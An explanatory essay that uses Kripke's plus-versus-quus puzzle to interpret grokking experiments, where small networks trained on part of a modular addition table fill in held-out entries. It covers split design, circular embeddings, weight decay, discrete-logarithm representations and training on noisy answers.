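# Held-out pairs in finite addition tables as a test of plus versus quus

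## Plus, quus, and a task with p-squared possible inputs

Quus is an invented arithmetical function that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The American philosopher Saul Kripke introduced it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) to raise a problem about meaning. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both quus and addition. Kripke asks what makes it true that this person meant addition, not quus, by "+".

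Some experiments on small neural networks resemble a test of plus versus quus. Researchers train a network on part of an addition table, then check whether it can supply the missing entries. Often it gets all of them right. This doesn't by itself show that the network has learned addition rather than a quus-like imitation, because the tables are finite, whereas there are infinitely many natural numbers.

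### The sum 68 + 57

Kripke's example starts with a sum that someone has never done before, 68 + 57. The person has done plenty of additions, none of them with a number above 56. (This is false of almost any adult, but the choice of 57 is only for convenience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out, people are finite and the series of numbers is not, so there is always some number that a given person has never reached.) The person works out the sum and gets 125. A sceptic now objects that the answer should have been 5, because in the past the person used "+" for quus:

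> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus, in Kripke's usage, is ordinary addition, which has a value for every pair of natural numbers. Quus is a stranger function, but the lecture slides *Kripkenstein* (2009) point out that it is just as well defined. The person's past answers to sums are all correct for both functions. The sceptic says that if the person wants to go on using "+" as before, they should answer 5.

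Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild" and does not expect anyone to believe it. But he argues that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

Redoing the sum does not answer Kripke's sceptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone thinks or means, but it is metalinguistically correct only if the person's sign "+" stands for addition. The slides give an example where meaning affects whether a written sum is true: "10111 + 1 = 11000" is true if the writer counts in base two but false if the writer counts in base ten. The marks and the facts about numbers are the same in both cases, but the writers mean different things. The sceptic accepts all the arithmetic, and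 also grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. The sceptic concludes that if even then no fact can be found that settles what the person means, there is no such fact.

### Past answers, dispositions and mistakes

The most obvious fact to offer is the person's record of past answers, but it fails because it is finite. In a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke observes that he had given himself only finitely many examples of the function he meant by "+", and that many functions fit them. Someone who has added numbers in the thousands can rule out quus as Kripke first defines it, but the sceptic can then choose a higher cut-off. A rival function doesn't even need a cut-off. Simon Blackburn's *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) describes a "bent" rule that differs from addition only for the pair 57 and 68. A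 quus-like rival is any function that agrees with the intended function on every case so far and differs from it on some other case.

One natural reply is that people learn addition as a rule that covers new cases, not as a list of answers. To add x and y, a person can count out x marbles, count out y marbles, combine the two heaps and count the total. Kripke answers that the person has also applied the word "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps they have always meant "quount", which is like counting except that it gives 5 for a heap made by joining two others when either of them held 57 marbles or more. The same objection applies to the column method taught in school, since a teacher has to explain it in further words and signs. Any rule used to fix the meaning of "+" needs another rule to fix its own meaning.

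A better candidate is what the person *would have* said. Nobody asked for 68 + 57 yesterday, but if someone had, the person would have answered 125. A person can be disposed to give an answer without ever giving it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Dispositionalism is the view that meaning plus consists in being disposed to answer with the sum. It does rule out the original quus. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, the philosopher Henry Jackman calls the appeal to what one would have said the naive, natural and obvious response.

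Kripke's finitude objection is that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reaching the end of them, so the person isn't disposed to give any answer when asked to add two such numbers. The sceptic therefore redefines quus to agree with addition wherever the person has any disposition to answer, and to give 5 everywhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this function skaddition. Everything the person has said or would say fits skaddition as well as it fits plus.

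A dispositionalist can try to extend the dispositions by imagining the person with a longer life and a much larger brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows what such a creature would do. It might go mad, or start answering by some quus-like rule. If the dispositionalist adds that the creature must carry out its intention to add, they assume what is in dispute, that the intention was to add and not to skadd.

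Blackburn thinks that the objection proves too much. A brittle glass would break if someone struck it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before it got there. Dispositions in general cover endless circumstances that will never arise. By the same reasoning, the person's answer for two enormous numbers could be the one they would reach by repeating, often enough, procedures they are already disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two criticisms of this. The first is that using a procedure already means following a rule, and the argument was meant to establish which rule the person follows. The second, from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, is that the glass could stay just as it is on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person able to handle the enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, and what someone would do with such a brain is little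 evidence of the dispositions they have now. Boghossian's point seems right for people. It is less clear how far it applies to a method that needs only more paper and more time, which matters a good deal when the adder is a machine.

The error objection is that some of the answers a person is disposed to give are wrong, and nothing in the dispositions marks them as wrong. It differs from the finitude objection, which is that dispositions leave most sums without any answer, and it applies to small numbers as much as large ones. If Smith regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19, we would ordinarily say that Smith means plus and has made a mistake. But if Smith's dispositions define the function, then the function is addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer.

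Jackman replies that a speaker's dispositions have to be weighed together, not matched to the meaning of a word one by one. If someone calls a raccoon a cat in bad light, that is an error because it clashes with what the same person would say close up in good light, and with much else that they firmly believe. In the same way, an answer of 28 is an error if it clashes with the rest of what Smith does with numbers. This account handles occasional slips, but it works less well when a mistake is so thorough that there is little left for it to clash with. Jackman is more cautious about finitude, granting that it raises a real issue but doubting that it supports a properly sceptical conclusion.

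Kripke's main complaint is that dispositions concern what a person *will* say, while meaning plus has to do with what the person *should* say. Philosophers still disagree about what this demand means and whether it is fair. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the philosopher Claudine Verheggen judges the issues raised by Kripke's book to be as unresolved as they were at the start. Experiments on networks can contribute little to that part of the dispute, since they record only which answers a network gives. They bear on the narrower question of whether those answers single out one function from its rivals.

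### Meaning and prediction

Kripke's problem is easily confused with a much older one, raised by David Hume in the eighteenth century. Hume asked what entitles anyone to reason from cases they have observed to cases they have not. Someone who has always found bread of a certain appearance nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish them too. But as Henderson sets out the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf will be different. The past success of such expectations doesn't justify them either, because appealing to it already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

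Hume's problem is about what will happen, while Kripke's is about what somebody meant, so a complete forecast would not solve Kripke's. A list of every answer that a person will ever give, or would give if asked, would remove Hume's worry about those answers, since nothing would be left to predict. The finitude objection would remain, because the list would be finite and skaddition would fit it.

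Kripke himself illustrates the difference with the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about prediction. Roughly, something is grue if it is green up to a chosen date and blue after that. The abstract of *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993) quotes the contrast. Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Kripke asks how anyone can tell that "green" did not mean grue all along, in which case the word now applies to the sky and not to the grass.

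Both problems come up with neural networks. Whether a trained network will give the right answer to a sum that was missing from its training is a matter of prediction, and a researcher can settle it by putting the sum to the network. Which function the network computes, given all the answers it gives or could give, is closer to what Kripke asked. (It is not quite the same, since one can ask it without supposing that a network means anything by its symbols.)

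### Addition modulo p

Addition modulo p works like the hours on a clock. Take two numbers from 0 to p − 1, add them, and keep the remainder after dividing by p. If p is 5, then 3 + 4 makes 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is 2. In most of the experiments p is a prime number, one that only 1 and itself divide exactly. The complete list of answers is called the operation table, and for p = 5 it looks like this:

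| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

There are p choices for the first number and p for the second, so the table has p × p entries, or 25 in this case. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used p = 97 in *Grokking*, so their table has 9,409 entries.

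To run the experiment on the small table, a researcher might choose 20 of the 25 pairs at random as training pairs and train a network on them and their answers. The other five are held-out pairs, used only to test the network. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the visible entries must be enough to work out the blanks. Strictly speaking, the visible entries in the addition table never determine the blanks. Each of the five blanks could hold any of five numbers, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 ways to complete the table, all consistent with the training pairs. One is addition modulo 5, and the other 3,124 are quus-like rivals. A network that gets all five held-out pairs right has avoided all of these rivals.

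The network receives each number as a token, a symbol without digits or size, so at the start of training nothing connects the symbol for 3 with the symbol for 4. For each token, the network learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. Any order that develops among the embeddings must come from the equations in which the tokens appear together.

Power and colleagues found that a network can reach near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs early on, while its answers to the held-out pairs are still no better than guesses. If training continues, accuracy on the held-out pairs can start to climb long afterwards and reach 100 per cent. They named this late rise grokking. Its timing drew attention to these tables, because one would normally take the early results as a sign that the network had memorised the training pairs and would not improve further.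 The rise is striking because a memorised list of the training answers would not help with a pair that is not in the list.

### Where the table and Kripke's example part

Kripke's argument depends on a number larger than any a person has added so far. In the first version this number is 57, and in the finitude objection it is some number too long for anyone to add. There are always larger numbers than those a person has added, and the sceptic makes plus and its rival differ on those.

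A network trained on the closed 5 × 5 table has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 4, so nobody can ask it for 5 + 1, let alone 68 + 57. If a rival to addition modulo 5 differs from it anywhere in the table, it does so among 25 known pairs, and a researcher can check them all. Other functions match the whole table and differ from addition modulo 5 only from 5 upwards, as quus differs from plus only from 57 upwards, but no input to this network could reveal which of them, if any, it computes.

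Two questions remain. What does a network's success on the held-out pairs of a closed table show about plus and quus? And what would a task need to test Kripke's case, in which there are infinitely many numbers?

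## Filling in a 97-by-97 table

Power and colleagues tested twelve operations, nine on the numbers from 0 to 96 and three on the ways of reordering five objects. Their network was a small transformer, the type behind today's large language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights (the numbers that training changes), not counting its embeddings. For each run, they drew the training pairs at random from the full table.

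Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as training pairs. Here x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The network was almost perfect on the training pairs within 1,000 steps, each a small adjustment of all the weights. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

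This run was an extreme case, because Power and colleagues had left out weight decay to show how late the rise can come. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the pairs keeps increasing it. On one of the reordering tables, weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. When the training pairs made up between 25 and 30 per cent of that table, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait for the rise by 40 to 50 per cent.

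The network failed to fill in the blanks of some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the training pairs but made no progress on the held-out pairs within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Yet this formula is as definite as addition, and anyone who knew it could fill in every blank. So "regular" has to mean regular for a given kind of network, which may differ from what a mathematician would call regular.

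### Counting the rivals

With half of the 9,409 entries held out, there are about 4,705 blanks. By the same count as for the 5 × 5 table, there are 97^4705 ways to fill them, or roughly 10^9348. All but one of these are quus-like rivals of addition modulo 97, and a network that fills every blank correctly has avoided them all.

Such networks can represent irregular tables as well as tidy ones. In Yuxi Liu's *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* (2023), a small network trained on a randomly generated table memorised its training pairs perfectly and, as expected, did not generalise. Something about training must therefore favour addition.

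### Symbols in a regular arrangement

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) looked for the answer in the embeddings. They studied a simplified network that adds the embeddings of the two input symbols and passes the total to a decoder, which turns it into an output. Their first task was ordinary addition of small numbers without wrapping round, so 9 + 9 is 18.

Suppose 6 + 8 is a training pair and 5 + 9 is held out. Suppose also that training has arranged the embeddings so that those of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8. The four embeddings are then the corners of a parallelogram, and the decoder receives the same sum for both pairs. Since it outputs 14 for 6 + 8, it must also output 14 for 5 + 9.

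Some parallelograms imply others. Write E₀ for the embedding of 0, E₁ for that of 1, and so on, and suppose that pairs with the same sum always have the same total:

> 0 + 4 = 1 + 3, so E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁
>
> 1 + 5 = 2 + 4, so E₅ − E₂ = E₄ − E₁
>
> Therefore E₃ − E₀ = E₅ − E₂, which means that E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃

A network that has learned 0 + 5 will now get 2 + 3 right, although none of the four pairs in the first two lines adds up to 5. With a few more pairs, the six symbols from 0 to 5 have to be evenly spaced along a straight line. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for the numbers from 0 to 9, a random selection of pairs would usually force this arrangement once it covered about 40 per cent of the table. The networks they trained showed a sharp change at about the same point.

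In addition modulo 97, adding 1 ninety-seven times leads back to the starting number, so steps of equal angle around a circle can represent it but equal steps along a straight line cannot. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, its embeddings formed a circle (in the two directions in which they varied most) just as its held-out accuracy became perfect.

The argument assumes that the decoder never gives the same answer for two different totals. A flexible enough decoder can learn to give the answer 4 for two unrelated totals, those for 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. The symbols can then lie anywhere, and all the rival completions are possible again. So the regular arrangement explains how a network can fill in the blanks, but not why training should produce that arrangement.

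### Why small weights favour addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer a two-stage explanation. Early in training, a network behaves much like a method that compares each new pair with the training pairs, using a measure of similarity fixed at the start. Such a measure cannot favour addition over the same table with its symbols shuffled, because no symbol has special status yet. They prove that a method of this kind does badly on average unless its training pairs make up at least some constant fraction of the table, however large the table is. Such a method can still fit the training pairs, which would account for the long period of memorising.

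Later, training changes the similarities themselves, and the size of the weights begins to matter. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that if a network fits every training pair by a clear margin and keeps its largest weight small, it gets most of the table right from far fewer pairs. As p grows, the share of the table it needs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the cube root of p.

Roughly, the reasoning behind such results is that networks with small weights can compute far fewer functions than networks in general, so few wrong functions are likely to fit the training pairs by chance. If a function is wrong in 100 of the 9,409 entries, the chance that a random half of the table misses all 100 is less than 1 in 10^30. If small-weight networks can compute few enough functions with at least that many errors, then probably each of those functions is wrong on some training pair, and any small-weight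 network that fits the training pairs must be nearly right on the rest. The argument needs only one fact about addition, that some small-weight network can compute it, and Mohamadi and colleagues construct one. It gives no reason to expect success on a table that no small-weight network can compute, which may be the trouble with x³ + xy² + y.

The theorem limits the proportion of wrong answers, so it doesn't rule out a function that differs from addition at a single entry, like Blackburn's. Only testing that entry can rule it out. The theorem also requires the training pairs to be a random sample, which is the more serious restriction.

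It leaves open whether training finds small weights. Musat (2025) proves in *The Geometry of Grokking* that it does in an idealised case where the steps and the weight decay are both vanishingly small. In that case, once the network fits its training pairs, further training reduces the overall size of the weights while keeping the fit. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) identifies this process with grokking and proves that several widely used training algorithms shrink weights in a suitable way.

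Other recent work has qualified the two-stage account. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and tracked each over a preselected period of training. The networks answered every training pair correctly throughout that period. Their training loss, which also depends on how confident the answers are, stayed above zero and varied by less than 8 per cent. Over the same period, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. So a network can start to generalise before it fits its training pairs with near-total confidence.

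The memorising stage isn't necessary either. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removed the delay on addition modulo 113 by changing the design of a transformer. When the network's internal vectors were held at a fixed length, training and held-out accuracy rose together from the start. Making the network attend equally to every input symbol also removed the delay. But on a table of reorderings of five objects, the fixed-length design fitted the training pairs perfectly and never generalised. Yildirim concludes that the design has to suit the symmetry of the task. Small weights are therefore only part of what selects addition, and the rest depends on the network's design.

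### Why a random split leaves quus out

Random splits are still the usual practice. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) repeats the half-and-half split on addition modulo 97, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 random pairs for training and the other 7,527 for testing. In Kripke's example, by contrast, the cases that the person has not met all lie on one side of a boundary. It is easy to adapt quus to the table:

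> x quus y = x + y modulo 97, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both numbers are below 57 in 57 × 57 = 3,249 of the table's entries. In the other 6,160, this quus gives 5. Addition modulo 97 also gives 5 in 80 of those (for instance, 60 + 42 = 102, which is 5 modulo 97), so the two functions differ in 6,080 entries.

A held-out half can contain only 4,705 of the entries that refute quus, so at least 1,375 of them are among the training pairs however the table is split, and on average about 3,040 are. This quus is therefore not one of the 10^9348 functions that fit the training pairs, and success on the held-out pairs adds no evidence against it. Raising the cut-off is very unlikely to change this. If quus departs from addition only when at least one of the numbers is 96, the two still differ in 191 entries, and the chance that a random training half contains none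 of them is below 1 in 10^57.

A random split also makes the task easier because about half of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, as when 12 + 80 is held out and 80 + 12 is not. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) describes runs on addition modulo 53 that left out one of every two mirror images. The best held-out accuracy was 0.85. Some of the loss came from having fewer pairs, since accuracy improved a good deal on a larger table with as many pairs as the original. Accuracy on the larger table was still not perfect.

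### Withholding every number from 57 upwards

The obvious way to copy Kripke's example is to train only on the 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. Forty of the network's symbols then appear in training only as answers (70 is the answer to 30 + 40) and never as numbers to be added, so training does not determine what their embeddings should be as inputs.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for their two-layer networks, renaming the input symbols before training changes only the names in the result. Swapping the symbols for 68 and 69 as first inputs leaves the training set unchanged, because neither symbol occurs there as an input. The network is therefore exactly as likely to answer 71 for 68 + 3 as for 69 + 3. Likewise, it is equally likely to give any particular answer for each of the 40 unseen symbols. Added to the same number, these symbols have 40 different right answers,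 so the network's average accuracy on them cannot exceed 1 in 40.

We would learn nothing about plus and quus from that failure. A person asked to add 3 to a sign they had never seen would do no better. Kripke's adder, by contrast, has never added 57 but can read the numeral, count up to it and place it between 56 and 58.

### Withholding a single block

An intermediate design holds out only the 1,600 pairs in which both numbers are 57 or more, a 40 × 40 block of the table, leaving 7,809 pairs for training. The symbol for each of these larger numbers now appears in training 57 times as the first number and 57 times as the second, so the network has plenty of examples from which to learn its embedding.

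Kripke's sum, 68 + 57, falls inside the block, and the right answer modulo 97 is 28. A quus-like rival that gives 5 whenever *both* numbers are 57 or more agrees with addition on all 7,809 training pairs and differs from it on all 1,600 held-out pairs. About 10^3179 functions fit these training pairs, far fewer than the 10^9348 that fit the random split, but this time the quus-like rival is one of them. The number of rivals that an experiment excludes is therefore a poor guide to whether it excludes the relevant ones.

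The training pairs contain enough to work out the answer, if the symbols lie at regular angles on a circle and the decoder gives each total angle its own answer:

> 68 + 10 = 50 + 28, so the angle from 50 to 68 equals the angle from 10 to 28
>
> 75 + 10 = 57 + 28, so the angle from 57 to 75 equals the angle from 10 to 28
>
> Therefore 68 and 57 have the same total angle as 50 and 75

The pair 50 + 75 is in the training set with the answer 28, so the network must answer 28 for 68 + 57. Every pair used here, apart from 68 + 57, has a number below 57, and a similar chain reaches each of the 1,600 held-out entries. But a network could also fit the training pairs while treating two large numbers differently. The theorem about small weights doesn't rule this out, because a function that is wrong only inside the held-out block still fits every training pair.

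There seems to be no published experiment that withholds this block from the table for addition modulo 97. Several come near it.

Results from the smallest possible version are discouraging. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to multiply two signs, each +1 or −1, which is equivalent to addition modulo 2. They withheld one of the four combinations. In all five runs, a standard transformer was always right on the combinations it had seen and always wrong on the missing one. When they added a mask that steered the network's attention in a pattern they had designed for the task, it was always right.

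Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, had described the tendency behind this failure, a preference for the lowest-degree formula that fits the visible cases. Suppose x and y can each be 1 or −1, and the missing combination is −1 with −1. The formula x + y − 1 matches the product xy in the other three cases and has a lower degree, but it gives −3 for the missing case, which has the wrong sign.

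We should not expect the same failure in the 97-by-97 table, because with only two symbols the training set is one row and one column, and −1 appears only in products with +1, which change nothing. This is like learning addition from sums where one number is always 0. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) consider a similar training set with more than two symbols, where one factor is always 1, in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*. If the symbols are points spaced evenly round a circle, multiplying two of them adds their angles, so the task is modular addition again. They prove that certain simple models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, are still biased towards the formula of lowest degree, here x + y − 1. When the symbols were plain integers, transformers sometimes learned the simplest formula and sometimes a more complicated one.

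The formula x + y − 1 fits only because a single row and column are visible. Once there is a second row, it fails there, and so does every other formula of its degree. With 57 rows and columns visible, the simplest formula that fits the points on the circle is the product itself, and the same preference would lead to addition. (Power and colleagues did not supply their network with points on a circle, of course. It had to find an arrangement for itself.)

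Another experiment has the right shape but uses ordinary sums. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, took symbols standing for numbers such as −4 to 4, trained models on certain whole rows and columns, and tested them on the remaining combinations. Their models give a number as output instead of choosing a symbol. For models whose internal representation is fixed, they prove that the answers on the withheld pairs are the right sums multiplied by a constant:

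> m = kS / (1 + (k − 2)S)

Here k is the number of visible rows, with the same number of columns, and S measures how far the representation encodes the two symbols separately rather than as a pair. S is at most ½, and at that value m is 1 and the answers are exact. In one of the paper's examples, k is 1 and S is 0.4, so m is about 0.67 and a sum of 6 comes out as 4. With k = 57, the same formula gives m = 0.99. Networks trained on images of digits also shrank the sums in this way, but less so with larger training sets.

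These models follow neither plus nor quus on the withheld pairs. They extend the pattern in the right direction but fall short, because they have partly memorised the pairs they saw. It is hard to say what falling short would mean in a table of bare symbols, where 27 is no closer to 28 than 5 is.

The nearest result for modular addition itself is a theorem by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan. They consider a structured, non-random split that puts nearly half of the table in the training set, for any prime from 101 upwards. They prove that a sufficiently wide network can go from getting every held-out pair wrong to getting every one right. The proof starts from specially constructed weights, and they do not show that a network with ordinary random weights would ever reach such weights.

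## Complete tables that fit two operations, and tables with exceptions

A network that gets every entry of a closed table right has avoided every quus-like rival inside the table, but the table may still fit more than one operation. Two operations can have tables that differ only in the names of their symbols, and a network trained on bare tokens isn't given those names.

### Multiplication modulo 5 and addition modulo 4

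Multiplication modulo 5 also keeps only the remainder, so 3 × 4, which makes 12, gives 2. If we set aside 0, which turns every product into 0, the numbers from 1 to 4 remain, and each of them is a power of 2:

> 2⁰ = 1
>
> 2¹ = 2
>
> 2² = 4
>
> 2³ = 8, which is 3 modulo 5

The next power, 2⁴ = 16, is 1 modulo 5, so the powers repeat every four steps. Multiplying two powers of 2 means adding their exponents. Since 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², their product modulo 5 is 2⁵, which equals 2¹, or 2.

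Here is the table for multiplication modulo 5, with the rows and columns in the order of the powers:

| × | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Now write 0 for 1, 1 for 2 and 2 for 4 throughout, and leave 3 alone. The result is the table for addition modulo 4:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
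| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each number's exponent is its discrete logarithm. These exponents can be assigned in more than one way. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 5 are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and their exponents turn multiplication into addition just as well.

Power and colleagues point out that the same is true for every prime p. Multiplying the numbers from 1 to p − 1 modulo p has the same table as addition modulo p − 1, apart from the names, and division likewise matches subtraction. Their network could not have told such tables apart. In their experiments, division and subtraction modulo 97 did need about the same amount of training data. (Those two tables are not an exact match, since division modulo 97 corresponds to subtraction modulo 96, but they are close.)

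### A transformer that uses logarithms

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, analysed the internals of a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Excluding 0, there are 112 × 112 = 12,544 pairs, and Nguyen used 30 per cent of them for training. The transformer had memorised the training pairs after about 500 passes through them. It generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000, and by the end it answered every held-out pair correctly.

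Each symbol's embedding was a list of 128 numbers. We can plot the first number from each of the 112 lists, then the second number from each, and so on. With the symbols in their usual order (1, 2, 3, ...), the plots look like noise. When Nguyen put the symbols in the order of the powers of 3, which begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, the plots showed regular waves, with only four frequencies standing out. The neurons further inside the transformer showed the same pattern. In the order of the powers, 496 of the 512 had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, while in the usual order none did.

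Nguyen concludes that the transformer represents each number by its discrete logarithm and adds the logarithms, using the same trigonometry as networks trained on modular addition. The pattern held for ten primes from 59 to 113, and for about 80 per cent of the random starting points tried with 113.

Nguyen suggests that earlier researchers missed the pattern because they kept the numbers in their usual order. This isn't quite fair, because *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already rearranged the weights of a simpler network, trained on multiplication modulo 97, and found them periodic. Nguyen's new result is about transformers.

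The noise in the usual order is unsurprising, since bare tokens have no order. The waves are more informative, because memorising the training pairs would not require them.

### Adding or multiplying

Whether this transformer adds or multiplies seems to depend on how we label its tokens. If a researcher relabeled its 112 tokens with their discrete logarithms, it would give correct sums modulo 112 without any change to its weights. There are 48 ways to do this, one for each number whose powers modulo 113 run through everything from 1 to 112. One can also reverse Nguyen's description and say that a network trained on addition modulo 112 reduces addition to multiplying powers of 3.

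But relabelling can't turn the transformer into a device for any operation we like. Every row of its table contains each symbol exactly once. In a table for picking the larger of two numbers, the row for the largest number would have the same answer in every column, so no relabelling could produce that table. The waves in the embeddings don't depend on names either. A network that had stored all 12,544 answers one by one would produce the same table without the waves.

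Sliding one strip of a slide rule along another adds two lengths, whatever is printed on the strips. The user can read off sums if the marks are evenly spaced, or products if they are spaced logarithmically. Similarly, Nguyen's transformer combines positions on a circle whatever numbers its tokens stand for, but whether it multiplies modulo 113 also depends on which token stands for which number.

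This uncertainty differs from the one between plus and quus, which give different answers to 68 + 57. Addition and multiplication under the right names always give the same answers, so no held-out pair can help decide between them. The case is more like "10111 + 1 = 11000", which is true or false depending on what the writer's numerals stand for. The transformer's tokens have no use outside the table, whereas people also use numerals to count, measure and give change, and these uses normally settle what "3" stands for unless a sceptic reinterprets them too.

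### Two rules in one table

Power and colleagues also trained their network on an operation made from two others:

> x ∘ y = x / y modulo 97, if y is odd
>
> x ∘ y = x − y modulo 97, if y is even

So 10 ∘ 5 is 2, but 10 ∘ 4 is 6. Like quus, this operation uses one of two rules, depending on a condition. The network had to learn from the training pairs which of the 97 possible second numbers required division, and it still generalised to the held-out pairs.

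Success on held-out pairs therefore doesn't show that a network has learned one uniform rule. If a researcher had tested this network only on the 4,753 pairs with an even second number, its answers would have looked like plain subtraction. Similarly, a network trained on a random half of the table for quus modulo 97 might well learn quus, since its training set would include many of the entries where quus differs from addition.

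### Wrong answers in the training set

A network can learn exceptions that follow no rule. In an appendix, Power and colleagues report giving up to 3,000 training pairs the answers to other, randomly chosen pairs. The network always eventually fit its whole training set, including the wrong answers. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on its performance on held-out pairs, but larger numbers clearly reduced it.

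In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a random half of the table for addition modulo 97. The network had a single layer of 500 neurons between input and output. For 35 per cent of the training pairs, about 1,650, they replaced the answer with a number picked at random.

Without weight decay, the network was almost perfect on the held-out pairs and on the training set, where it reproduced the wrong answers too. It had learned addition with about 1,650 exceptions. With strong weight decay, it was still right on the held-out pairs, but its accuracy on the training set levelled off at about 65 per cent. The other 35 per cent were the pairs with random answers. The network gave the true sums for those pairs, although it had never been shown them. With moderate weight decay, it memorised some of the random answers and gave the true sums for the rest.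 When Doshi and colleagues made weight decay stronger still, the network first learned to add and then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero.

When a pair's training answer was random, two of the 97 possible answers stood out in the network's scores, the random answer and the true sum. Without weight decay, the random answer scored higher. With moderate weight decay, the two scores were close, and with strong weight decay, the true sum scored much higher.

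Doshi and colleagues then pruned (removed neurons from) the network trained without weight decay. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in a regular wave as the input number increased, and others had no such pattern. When the researchers removed the least regular neurons first, the network stopped giving the random answers but still added correctly. Removing the most regular neurons first lowered accuracy on held-out pairs but left the random answers intact. Addition and its exceptions were therefore largely in different neurons. Wrong answers and weight decay affected networks trained on multiplication in almost exactly the same way, which is expected because the two tables differ little except in their labels.

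This result doesn't answer Kripke's error objection, which says that nothing in a person's dispositions marks some answers as mistakes. The mistakes depend on one group of neurons and the sums on another, but this only shows that pruning can separate answers that fit a pattern from answers that don't. An answer can be correct without fitting a pattern. For example, the past tense of "go" is "went", although the rule that gives "jumped" would give "goed".

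Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, build a mathematical model of learning from such mixtures, in which most of the training answers follow a rule and the rest are random. They treat the random answers as facts to be remembered, and acknowledge that in the training data these facts are the same as errors. Whether reproducing the random answers counts as success depends on whether the researcher is interested in the facts or only in the rule. If Doshi and colleagues had wanted a table with 1,650 irregular entries, they would have judged the network without weight decay a success and the one with strong weight decay a failure.

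### Addition inside networks that get the sums wrong

The neat division between neurons may be partly due to the network's design. Each neuron in Doshi and colleagues' main experiments squared its input. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used the more common type of neuron, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with 0. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 with as many as 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. At that level, the network answered held-out pairs poorly. But when Liu and Lu deleted all but the strongest wave in each neuron's weights, the same network's answers became almost perfect. Removing whole neurons helped much less, which suggests that individual neurons contributed both to addition and to the exceptions.

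Some network designs cannot store every exception. If a network treats its two inputs identically, it has to give the same answer to 12 + 80 as to 80 + 12, so it can't learn a wrong answer for only one of them.

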